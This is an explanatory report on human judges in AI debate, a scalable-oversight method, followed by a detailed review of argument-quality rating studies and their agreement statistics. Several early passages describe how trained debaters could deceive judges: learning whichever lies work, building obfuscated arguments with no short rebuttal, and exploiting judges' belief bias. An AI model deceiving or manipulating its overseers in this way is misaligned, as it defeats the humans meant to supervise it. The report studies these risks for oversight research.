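# How reliably human judges assess argument quality on contested questions in AI debate

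## What does a judge do in an AI debate, and what would make one reliable?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows less than they do, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check by themselves.

The wider problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. Ordinary training uses human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward whatever scored well. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one, but they may approve a long proof that has a subtle flaw. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues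 (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training then produces a model that merely sounds truthful.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as still one of the primary approaches to this problem in October 2026. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence about judges comes from experiments. "Debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats this as a separate technique because it has no judge to persuade.

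### How the game works

In the original version, which is zero-sum, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The judge's verdict serves as the training signal, and training adjusts the debaters to make winning more likely. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs have done. After training, the model can give its opening answer without holding a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also expected a second model to learn to predict human verdicts and replace human judges in most debates. That model could then repeat a systematic human error in far more debates than people ever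 read.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have picked Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have picked Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches or the February weather, because the debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides are strong and choose their best line, the outcome on that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

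A mathematical example shows how little skill the judge might need. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that last number is prime.

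Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the person with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time (roughly, its running time does not explode as questions get longer). In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

that is, if there is some opening x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". With a single proposed answer and no opponent, such a judge can handle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to check. With optimal debaters and polynomially many turns, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which include perfect play in games of limited length. The proposal treats the result as an analogy only. H applies the same rule at every step and never loses the thread, and no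 human judge comes with that guarantee.

Debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues word as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy win, and training should push both debaters toward honesty. Otherwise, training pushes them toward whichever lies work. They call the claim empirical, to be tested in each setting. It can fail even when the judge pays close attention. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts one such failure, the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The dishonest side builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest side has no short rebuttal.

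### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether the second debater helps, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison condition called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being right. The judge sees both possible answers, questions the consultant and then decides. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a non-expert also faces a single expert who may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use is similar, because a person hears one model's answer and has to accept or reject it.

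Giving the consultant even odds of defending the right answer makes consultancy comparable with a debate between one right and one wrong answer, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says this probably makes it a weak baseline, and adds an "open" version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A real assistant may well be right far more than half the time, so even if debate beats standard consultancy, it may not beat asking an assistant directly.

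### Why the judge is the uncertain part

Developers can make the debaters stronger with more training, but they have much less control over the judge. Irving and colleagues worried first about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's correction may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

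The judge may also not understand the step in dispute. A debate over a proof thousands of pages long might narrow to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. In principle the judge can still check its form, much as anyone can see that "all blickets are daxes, this is a blicket, so it is a dax" is valid. The proposal doesn't establish whether real people do this well, or whether a debater could slip a flaw past them in such a step. Many judgments also require weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate focuses on one. A debate that ends in an honest admission that nobody can settle the question does little harm, but a successful lie could be disastrous.

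In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) turned these worries into a question for experiments on people. They argued that debate amplifies both good and bad judgment. If a judge is biased but adjusts once the bias is exposed, an honest debater can expose it, and the judge ends up deciding better than he or she would have alone. But if a judge welcomes misleading evidence for a favoured view and will not listen to an explanation of what is wrong with it, the best strategy is to supply more such evidence, and debaters will learn to do this in training. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. They acknowledged that this was only intuition, and that the region between failure and success might be very wide, or the threshold might differ so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on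 many of them.

Language models in 2019 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Such an experiment tests whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the dishonest debaters are unskilled, the honest side may win only because its opponents lie badly, which an AI system trained to win would not do. A judge is therefore reliable only if the honest side keeps winning after the other side has had every chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is one recent attempt to probe those weaknesses deliberately.

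A judge's weakness can be as ordinary as misunderstanding the question. Irving and Askell report an informal trial in which two debaters argued about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The judge had said very little during the debate, so the honest debater didn't know there was a misunderstanding to correct. For the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a judge's reliability depends partly on the debate's format, not only on the person judging.

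### Which questions allow a score

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can settle by other means; if developers already had the answers, they could train on those directly. But without the answers, experimenters can't tell whether the judge chose well. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. How much such a test reveals depends on which of three kinds of question it uses.

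Some questions are factual but unfamiliar. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The story determines the answer, and the judge has no opinion to defend. This difference in access, known as information asymmetry, is an imperfect stand-in for the gap between a person and a more capable AI system. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks what kind of advantage the debaters have over the judge. In tests like this one it is knowledge, but in a task that depends on reasoning it may be something else.

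Other questions are factual and disputed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold strong prior beliefs. An example of this type of claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. The claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific articles, and the experts' labels served as ground truth, the answers that an experiment treats as correct. The experimenters can use these labels to mark a judge's verdict right or wrong, even if the judge would reject the marking, but the marking is only as reliable as the experts who made the labels.

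Finally, people dispute some questions because of their values. Two residents could agree on every forecast of traffic and trade and still vote differently on whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about what is good or bad to survive even if everyone had full knowledge and unlimited time to think. On such questions, there is no agreed answer to score a judge against. The 2018 proposal acknowledged that someone might trust debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar criticism of the early tests with language models, telling Quanta Magazine that their questions had clearly right or wrong answers, while many other questions do not.

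Researchers can sometimes partly check a judge's reliability even when nobody knows the right answer. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Most people would accept that the name should make no difference, so a study could test whether a few steps of debate reduce its effect. This would test for one bias, but not whether the judge's hiring decisions were good.

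### Agreement, validity and accuracy

Where ground truth exists, the natural measure of a judge is accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that match it. Between two answers, a judge who flips a coin will score about 50%. Where no ground truth exists, researchers can still measure agreement, meaning how far people give the same verdicts. The raw percentage misleads, because people also agree by luck, and they do so more often when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey the standard corrections. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

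kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement people reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters, people who score single arguments outside a debate, each approve 80% of the arguments they read and give the same verdict on 70% of them. If each approved 80% at random, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the arguments and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06, which means the raters agree barely more than they would by chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, raw agreement is also 70%, but the two people use the categories more evenly, so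 chance agreement is 54% and kappa is about 0.35.

A high kappa doesn't show that ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. Raters who share a political outlook might score an argument's strength by whether they like its conclusion. Their scores would agree closely but would reflect their politics. Artstein and Poesio write that consistent ratings are necessary for showing validity but cannot ensure it, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

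Judges in an AI debate can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a panel gives identical verdicts on twenty debates, fifteen of them correct, but in the other five the same false argument fools every judge. Accuracy is 75%, yet kappa is 1 as long as the verdicts do not all fall on one side. A majority vote changes nothing because no judge dissents. If those verdicts feed into training, the debaters are rewarded for the false argument each time, and no disagreement among the judges reveals the error.

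Accuracy can also be misleading, because a judge can reach the right answer without assessing the arguments. For instance, liars often take longer to write, so a judge could score well by noting which debater took longer. Michael and colleagues prevented this by holding back each pair of speeches until both debaters had finished.

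## Can raters tell whether an argument is relevant from whether it is good?

In the original proposal for AI debate, the judge rewards the debater who said the most useful true thing. The judge therefore has to notice when a true statement is irrelevant to the question, however well written or moving it is. Computational linguists have studied a simpler version of this task by asking people to read short arguments from online forums and score each one for relevance and other qualities. These raters didn't have to pick a winner, and no opposing debater pointed out irrelevant arguments to them, so the results are only indirect evidence about debate judges.

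### What "relevant" can mean

In the loosest sense, an argument is relevant if it is on topic. Search engines use this sense of relevance. In Touché's *Argument Retrieval for Controversial Questions 2020* (2020), a competition for search engines that find arguments, human assessors label each document for its general topical relevance and, separately, for how well written it is.

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) defines two stricter senses of relevance. A premise, or reason the argument offers, is locally relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the argument's conclusion. An argument is globally relevant if it helps people reach a final answer on the wider issue. An argument that proves something nobody disputes can have locally relevant premises but little global relevance. For example, "Car exhaust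 contains nitrogen dioxide, so cars pollute the air" has a locally relevant premise, but the argument does little to settle whether a city should ban cars if both sides already accept that cars pollute.

Researchers sometimes switch between senses of relevance. *ArgAnalysis35K* (Joshi, Pitre and Haribhakta, 2023) explains global relevance as how related an argument is to the topic. It reports that in an earlier study by Gretz and colleagues, low-scoring and high-scoring arguments differed most in global relevance. Read this way, the result means that people dislike off-topic arguments, whereas under the 2017 definition it means that people reward arguments that move a dispute toward an answer, which would be much more encouraging for AI debate.

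The wording has also changed within a single research group. *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a follow-up study with crowd workers by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, shortens the definition of global relevance to whether an argument "helps arrive at agreement". On a contested question, people can reach agreement without reaching the right answer.

### Relevance among the fifteen dimensions

Wachsmuth and colleagues drew their definitions from a survey of work on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how discussion resolves disagreement). They arranged what they found into 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions, and eleven narrower ones.

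| Main dimension | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cogency: the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion | Local acceptability (the premises are worth believing), local relevance, local sufficiency (together the premises give enough support) |
| Effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience | Credibility of the author, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, arrangement |
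| Reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Global acceptability (the audience accepts the use of the argument and how the author states it), global relevance, global sufficiency (it rebuts the objections one could expect) |

No dimension separately measures whether an argument stays on topic. The closest is clarity, whose definition includes avoiding "deviation from the issue", so a rater who follows the definitions will mark a digression down for style as well as relevance.

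Relevance and sufficiency also overlap by definition, because premises that have nothing to do with a conclusion can't give it enough support. Even perfect raters' scores for the two would therefore be somewhat correlated. The overlap grows if raters treat relevance as a matter of degree. In their survey of the theory, Wachsmuth and colleagues describe a premise's relevance as the level of support it provides, and by that description a weak reason is automatically less relevant.

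### Four arguments about banning cars

Suppose residents disagree about whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Here are four arguments for a ban, and every factual claim in them is true.

| Argument | On the topic? | Locally relevant? | Globally relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a six-month trial, closing the centre to cars halved traffic injuries, and shops took as much money as before." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
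| "A car nearly hit my cousin on the high street last week." | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| "The first car arrived in the city centre in 1903." | Yes | No | No |
| "Last month a firefighter here died saving two children he had never met. A city with people like him deserves a centre without cars." | Only in its last few words | No | No |

The trial is relevant and strong. It concerns outcomes that residents care about, and it answers the shopkeepers' objection before anyone raises it.

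The story of the cousin's escape is a relevant but weak argument. It gives a reason to worry about cars, but a single incident shows almost nothing about how often such things happen. A careful rater would therefore give it a fair score for local relevance and a low one for local sufficiency. The story also barely helps settle the issue, since opponents of the ban presumably already know that cars sometimes endanger pedestrians.

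The date is accurate but irrelevant. A rater who takes "relevant" to mean "on the topic" would rate it as relevant, and might be more likely to do so because it is accurate.

The firefighter's story is irrelevant in every sense, but it could still get the highest score of the four for emotional appeal. If it wins readers over, it also deserves a high score for effectiveness, which Wachsmuth and colleagues define by whether an argument persuades. A rater could correctly give it both scores, but would be wrong to score it higher for relevance because it was moving.

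### How experts scored 304 arguments

To see whether people can apply these distinctions, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 short texts from a debate website, ten for each side of 16 issues, such as evolution versus creation and whether to ban plastic water bottles. Seven of the authors first practised on 20 other comments and agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.22 on any dimension. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters and counts the gap between ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than the gap between 1 and 3.

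After discussing the results and rewriting the guidelines, three of the authors scored every text from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on all 15 dimensions. For the 304 texts that all three accepted as arguments, alpha was 0.47 for local relevance and 0.42 for global relevance, compared with 0.44 for local sufficiency, 0.26 for emotional appeal and 0.51 for overall quality. Relevance was therefore no harder to agree on than most other qualities. But these figures overstate agreement among the three experts, because each comes from the two who agreed most on that dimension. All three gave the same score for local relevance on only 33% of the texts, and for global relevance on only 22%.

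The experts used the relevance and sufficiency scales differently. By majority score, 172 texts got the lowest mark for local sufficiency, but only 25 did for local relevance. At least 147 texts, nearly half, therefore had premises that the experts considered relevant to some degree but clearly not enough to support the conclusion. One text in favour of banning plastic water bottles got a 3 for local relevance and a 2 for local sufficiency from all three experts.

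This looks like the distinction between the cousin's near miss and the traffic trial, but an expert who formed a single impression of each argument and scored sufficiency more strictly could produce the same totals. A better test is whether the two scores rise and fall together from one argument to the next. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

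The experts' scores for local relevance correlated at 0.56 with their scores for local sufficiency and 0.61 with those for overall quality. Their scores for global relevance, meaning whether an argument helps to settle the issue, correlated at 0.70 with overall quality and 0.68 with both local relevance and local sufficiency. When the experts scored global relevance, they may have been scoring an argument's strength as much as its relevance.

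Emotional appeal correlated at only 0.27 with local relevance and 0.26 with global relevance. These low correlations are weak evidence that moving arguments did not fool the experts, because 235 of the 304 texts got the middle score for emotional appeal. Wachsmuth and colleagues note that many of the arguments made no use of emotion at all, so their study hardly tests cases like the firefighter's story.

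### How crowd workers scored the same arguments

The experts were researchers who had helped write the definitions. For the follow-up study, Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 crowdworkers rate the same 304 arguments on the same 15 dimensions, with ten workers rating each argument. They compared the average crowd score with the average expert score.

| Dimension | Agreement between the two closest experts (alpha) | Agreement between crowd average and expert average (alpha) |
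|---|---|---|
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The workers' ratings were much closer to the experts' on relevance than on sufficiency. Untrained people seem better at judging whether a reason bears on a conclusion than whether it is enough to support it.

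Wachsmuth and colleagues are generous in concluding that the crowd handled the task almost as well as the experts. The crowd's figures are not quite comparable with the experts', because averaging ten people's scores cancels out many individual errors that would remain in a single expert's scores. When they split the crowd's ratings into two groups of five, one group agreed with the experts at 0.41 on local relevance and 0.50 on global relevance, but the other at only 0.26 and 0.22.

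The same paper looked at what people mean when they complain about relevance in their own words. In earlier work by Habernal and Gurevych, crowd workers had picked the more convincing of two arguments and labelled the reasons for their choice, such as that the losing argument was off topic. Experts had scored both arguments in 736 of these pairs. Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the crowd's choices with the expert scores using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is close to 1 when the argument the crowd preferred nearly always has the higher expert score.

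When workers called the loser off-topic, tau was 0.95 for both local and global relevance, so this complaint can't be used to tell the two apart. Surprisingly, when workers complained of insufficient reasoning, tau was higher for local relevance (0.95) than for local sufficiency (0.74), and when they complained that the loser used irrelevant reasons, tau for local relevance was only 0.45. Arguments criticized for irrelevant reasons had an average expert score of 2.23 out of 3 for local relevance, compared with 1.60 for the off-topic ones.

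These results rest on only 10 pairs for off-topic, 11 for insufficient reasoning and 16 for irrelevant reasons. The workers were also comparing two arguments, so "irrelevant" may have meant only "less relevant than the other one". Still, a person who calls a reason irrelevant may just mean that it is a bad reason. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that some of the dimensions are hard to separate in practice and recommended simplifying the task.

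### A simpler task with no score for relevance

Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) took up that recommendation in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, working with four annotators who had advanced degrees in linguistics. Even these annotators had difficulty telling the 15 dimensions apart, according to *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), which describes the same project. The researchers therefore kept only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. They turned the eleven narrower dimensions into questions that raters were to bear in mind but did not have to answer, such as "Are the justifications relevant to the author's point?"

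They tried the new task on 200 of the original arguments, again with ten crowd ratings each. Agreement with the original experts was 0.46 for cogency, 0.48 for effectiveness, 0.48 for reasonableness and 0.55 for overall quality. The earlier crowd study had reported 0.27, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.43 on the full set. (Both 2020 papers give the earlier figures for effectiveness and reasonableness as 0.38 and 0.13, but the new task comes out ahead either way.)

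The improvement left no separate score for relevance, so nobody can check whether raters judged relevance at all or merely glanced at the question and gave their general opinion.

One low-scoring text in the project suggests how this might happen. A restaurant reviewer gave a burger chain two stars and complained, in one long unpunctuated sentence, that the drive-through was confusing and hurried. The review got the lowest possible score on all four scales. Ng and colleagues say it scored low on reasonableness because the personal experience does not contribute to a discussion of the business's quality. But a confusing drive-through seems a relevant reason for giving a burger chain two stars. The review is badly written, which may have lowered its scores for everything else.

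Ng and colleagues then collected ratings for 5,285 longer texts from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews. Crowd and expert ratings agreed least on the debate posts, at 0.14 for cogency and 0.21 for reasonableness, compared with 0.42 and 0.52 on the question-and-answer site. On the debate posts, correlations between the crowd's average scores for the four qualities ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. The experts' scores were less correlated, which the researchers took as a sign that experts are more discerning.

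### Relevance and quality in Webis-ArgQuality-20

Another set of ratings, Webis-ArgQuality-20, does keep relevance separate from quality. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) used search engines to collect texts on 20 topics. Crowd workers removed those that were not arguments, leaving 1,271. According to the documentation from Webis (2020), the research group that hosts the data, each text was rated from 0 to 4 for how well it fits its topic, with −2 for spam. The quality scores come from a different task, in which workers compared two arguments and chose the one with the better logical structure, the better style, or the greater usefulness in a debate.

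Scores for these three kinds of quality correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.63. Gienapp and colleagues found that a single underlying score, to which all three contributed about equally, could account for 73% of their variation. They do not report how any of the three relates to the relevance ratings. Both sets of scores are public, so anyone could calculate this, but the result would be hard to interpret.

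One difficulty is that the relevance ratings measure only whether a text is on topic, so the 1903 date would score well. Search engines had also picked the texts for matching the topic, which probably left few that were clearly off topic. That may have lowered the correlation, because correlations tend to shrink when one of the scores hardly varies.

The quality task also partly measured relevance. One of its examples of low usefulness in a debate was an argument about abortion that appealed to overpopulation, with the explanation that this evidence is "not very relevant to the issue". Workers who learned from such examples would mark arguments down for irrelevance when they were supposed to be judging quality. Prior beliefs also affect what people consider relevant, so someone very worried about overpopulation might disagree with the example.

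### Why correlations cannot settle the question

The correlation between relevance and quality ratings, whether high or low, does not reliably show whether raters confuse the two.

Unreliable ratings make correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between arguments and would show up again with new raters. If the errors in two ratings are independent of each other, then

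observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between relevance and quality is 0.6 and each rating has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. A researcher might conclude from this low figure that the raters had distinguished relevance from quality, when in fact they had rated both unreliably.

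A rater who likes an argument may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the extreme case, their scores for relevance and quality correlate perfectly even though they never considered relevance.

Something similar seems to have happened in the expert study. If the experts' errors had been independent, the formula would cap the correlation between local and global relevance at √(0.47 × 0.42), or about 0.44, even if the two were the same quality. This takes alpha as a rough measure of reliability. The reported correlation was 0.68. Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated it separately for each expert and then averaged the results, so it includes the effect of whatever pushed an expert's two scores in the same direction. The comparison is rough, because alpha counts it as disagreement when one expert is consistently stricter than another and a correlation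 ignores this, but the gap is large.

Another possible explanation, besides a halo, is that raters read the same text differently. Ng and colleagues describe a forum post that seemed to defend censorship but may have been sarcastic. One annotator took it literally and rated its effectiveness 1 out of 5, while another read it as ironic and gave it a 5. A misreading like this could change several of a rater's scores at once, even if the rater understood each dimension.

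One partial remedy is to correlate one expert's relevance scores with a different expert's quality scores, so that no single person's impression affects both. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) notes that the data include each expert's individual scores, so this requires no new ratings. This method would not remove impressions the experts share, such as a liking for fluent prose.

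Length may also influence all three quality scores in Webis-ArgQuality-20, each of which correlates with word count at between 0.63 and 0.65. Controlling for length with the standard partial correlation formula reduces the correlation between logical quality and style from 0.63 to about 0.37. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a good argument needs room for its reasons.

The difference between experts and crowd workers is also hard to interpret, because Ng and colleagues averaged ten crowd ratings for each text but at most three expert ratings, and averaging more ratings reduces random error. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.87, and the average of three about 0.67. A true correlation of 0.9 between two qualities would then appear as about 0.78 in the crowd's scores and 0.60 in the experts'. The lower correlation would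 make the experts seem better at telling the two qualities apart even if they were not.

The same caution applies to conclusions about theory. In *Structure or Content?*, Feger counts the correlation between local and global relevance as support for the view that reasonableness depends on cogency. That view may well be right, but a halo effect would produce the same correlation.

### An experiment that could settle it

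Wachsmuth and colleagues left the analysis of cause and effect to future work. Their two studies, the project by Ng and Lauscher, and Webis-ArgQuality-20 all collected ratings of arguments as people had written them. An experimenter would have to vary either relevance or quality while holding the other constant to find out whether raters can separate the two.

The neatest way to vary relevance is to keep the argument and change the question. Joshi and colleagues point out that debaters use a line such as "accountability is important" on many topics, more convincingly on some than on others. Similarly, the finding that closing the centre to cars halved traffic injuries supports a car ban but is irrelevant to whether libraries should open longer. Because the wording stays the same, any difference in scores must come from how the argument relates to the question.

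To test this, an experiment would have to vary quality independently of relevance. It could vary clarity but not sufficiency, because an irrelevant premise is never sufficient. The experimenter could write a clear and a muddled version of the same finding, have other people confirm that both mean the same thing, and use each version both where the finding is relevant and where it is not. Each rater would judge many findings, but see each one in only one of these four combinations. Some raters would score only relevance, some only quality, and some both. Comparing the last group with the others would show how much one score affects the other when the same person gives both.

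If raters can tell relevance from quality, their relevance scores should fall when the question changes but stay the same when the wording gets worse. If clear wording alone raises the scores, a debater could make an irrelevant remark look relevant by phrasing it well. The experimenter could then add one sentence from an opponent explaining why the remark is irrelevant and see whether the scores fall.

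## How are crowd judgments of argument strength collected and checked?

A debate judge gives one verdict on one exchange, but researchers measuring argument strength usually combine several people's answers because a single answer is too unpredictable. The wording of the question affects how much people agree, and the method of combining answers affects which errors remain.

### Three ways of asking

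The most obvious method is a graded scale. Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate arguments with a slider from 0 to 1. A high rating meant a reader could easily understand the argument without further context. Gienapp and colleagues report that the ratings had an average intraclass correlation of 0.42, which they consider poor. This statistic estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the arguments rather than from differences between raters or chance.

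Numeric ratings are unreliable partly because raters have no common idea of what 0.7 means, and the step from 0.2 to 0.4 may not feel as large to them as the step from 0.6 to 0.8. Education doesn't seem to solve this. Gienapp and colleagues describe an earlier study that also struggled to get reliable ratings from students recruited through a foundation for the gifted, who used a four-point scale.

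In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) used a yes/no question instead of a rating scale. They asked 15 to 17 crowd workers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech, and scored the argument by the share who said yes.

The third method is to show people two arguments and ask them to choose between them. Habernal and Gurevych (2016) did this for convincingness, collecting five votes on each of more than 16,000 pairs drawn from 1,052 arguments on 32 issues.

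Choosing the better of two arguments seems easier than rating one, and Toledo and colleagues found much better agreement on choices. The average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.42 for pairs and only 0.10 for the yes/no question about quality. But the comparison favors the pairs, because the researchers used only those whose yes/no scores differed by at least 0.2, which left out the most evenly matched arguments. They also removed workers who often disagreed with the others about which argument was better, and applied no such rule to the yes/no answers about quality.

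The two questions also differed in substance. The yes/no question asked what the worker would recommend, while the other asked which argument "would have been preferred by most people". Two people who disagree about which argument is better may well agree about which is more popular. Some of the 0.42 therefore probably reflects a shared sense of what is popular, whereas a debate judge is supposed to say which answer is right.

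Both arguments in a pair also supported the same side, to limit the influence of the workers' own opinions. Habernal and Gurevych did the same. They also recorded each worker's own position, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of such datasets. These precautions are sensible for measuring quality, but the workers never chose between opposing sides, which is the only choice a debate judge makes.

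### How Gretz and colleagues rated 30,497 arguments

Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used the yes/no method on a much larger scale in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. They had 280 people, mostly crowd workers, write arguments of 35 to 210 characters for and against 71 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. Writers earned a bonus if raters later approved of their arguments.

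Ten raters then read each argument. They marked whether it supported or opposed the proposal, and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it "as is" in a speech on that side, regardless of their own opinion.

To keep out careless raters, the researchers admitted only 600 workers, all of whom had agreed well with other workers on the team's earlier tasks. They also inserted a hidden test question about which side an argument took before one in five arguments. They removed anyone who failed more than 20% of these questions, typically 5% to 10% of the workers, and discarded those workers' answers.

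They also gave more weight to some raters than to others. A rater's reliability score was his or her average kappa with other raters who had judged at least 50 of the same items. The score for an argument was then

score = (total reliability of the raters who said yes) / (total reliability of all its raters)

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.3 says yes and two raters with a reliability of 0.1 each say no. The weighted score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, although only a third of the raters said yes.

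To test the weighting, Gretz and colleagues found pairs of arguments that the weighted and unweighted scores ranked differently, then collected new votes on which argument was better. The voters agreed with the weighted score 59% of the time. A more complex statistical model called MACE, which estimates the raters' trustworthiness and the correct answers together, did about as well.

Weighting raters by reliability helps, but the system measures reliability by how often a rater agrees with the others. A rater who notices a subtle flaw that everyone else misses will agree less often and so get less weight.

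At the extremes, the scores look reasonable. "The interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" got the maximum score of 1 as an argument for banning payday loans. "I think the same as you, they should ban" got 0.09.

### Why raters agreed on stance but not on quality

Average agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.83 on which side an argument took and 0.12 on its quality. The same people answered both questions about the same arguments, so carelessness can't explain the gap. An argument's stance is usually clear from its text. Anyone who understands the sentence about interest rates can tell that it supports a ban. But to judge quality, a rater has to decide what makes an argument good and how good it must be to deserve a yes.

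Differences in strictness alone can produce a kappa this low. Suppose two raters rank ten arguments in the same order, but one would recommend the best nine and the other only the best three. They agree on the top three and the worst one, or 40% of the arguments. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.66, or about 0.09. Raters with a kappa of 0.12 could therefore agree considerably about which arguments are better, or they could have very different ideas of quality. These two cases can't be told apart from kappa alone.

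The hidden questions don't help here because they tested only stance. Toledo and colleagues, who introduced this procedure, chose stance because a test question needs a known answer and judgments of quality are relatively subjective. Recognising which side an argument is on takes much less skill than noticing that its premises don't support its conclusion, so a worker could pass every test while recommending every argument that sounded confident.

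Toledo and colleagues defend their kappa of 0.10 partly by pointing to the high agreement on stance, which they take as evidence that workers read the arguments carefully. That inference is fair, but researchers who screen raters on stance and then use their quality ratings are also assuming that careful readers evaluate arguments well.

### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two arguments shows only which one a rater prefers. To get a score for each argument, Gienapp and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every argument a strength *s* and assumes that

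probability that *i* beats *j* = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>)

Three of the earlier arguments for banning cars from a city centre were the six-month trial, the cousin's near miss and the date of the first car. If 20 of 30 people choose the trial over the near miss, and 20 of another 30 choose the near miss over the date, then the trial is twice as strong as the near miss, which is twice as strong as the date. If the date has a strength of 1, the near miss has 2 and the trial has 4.

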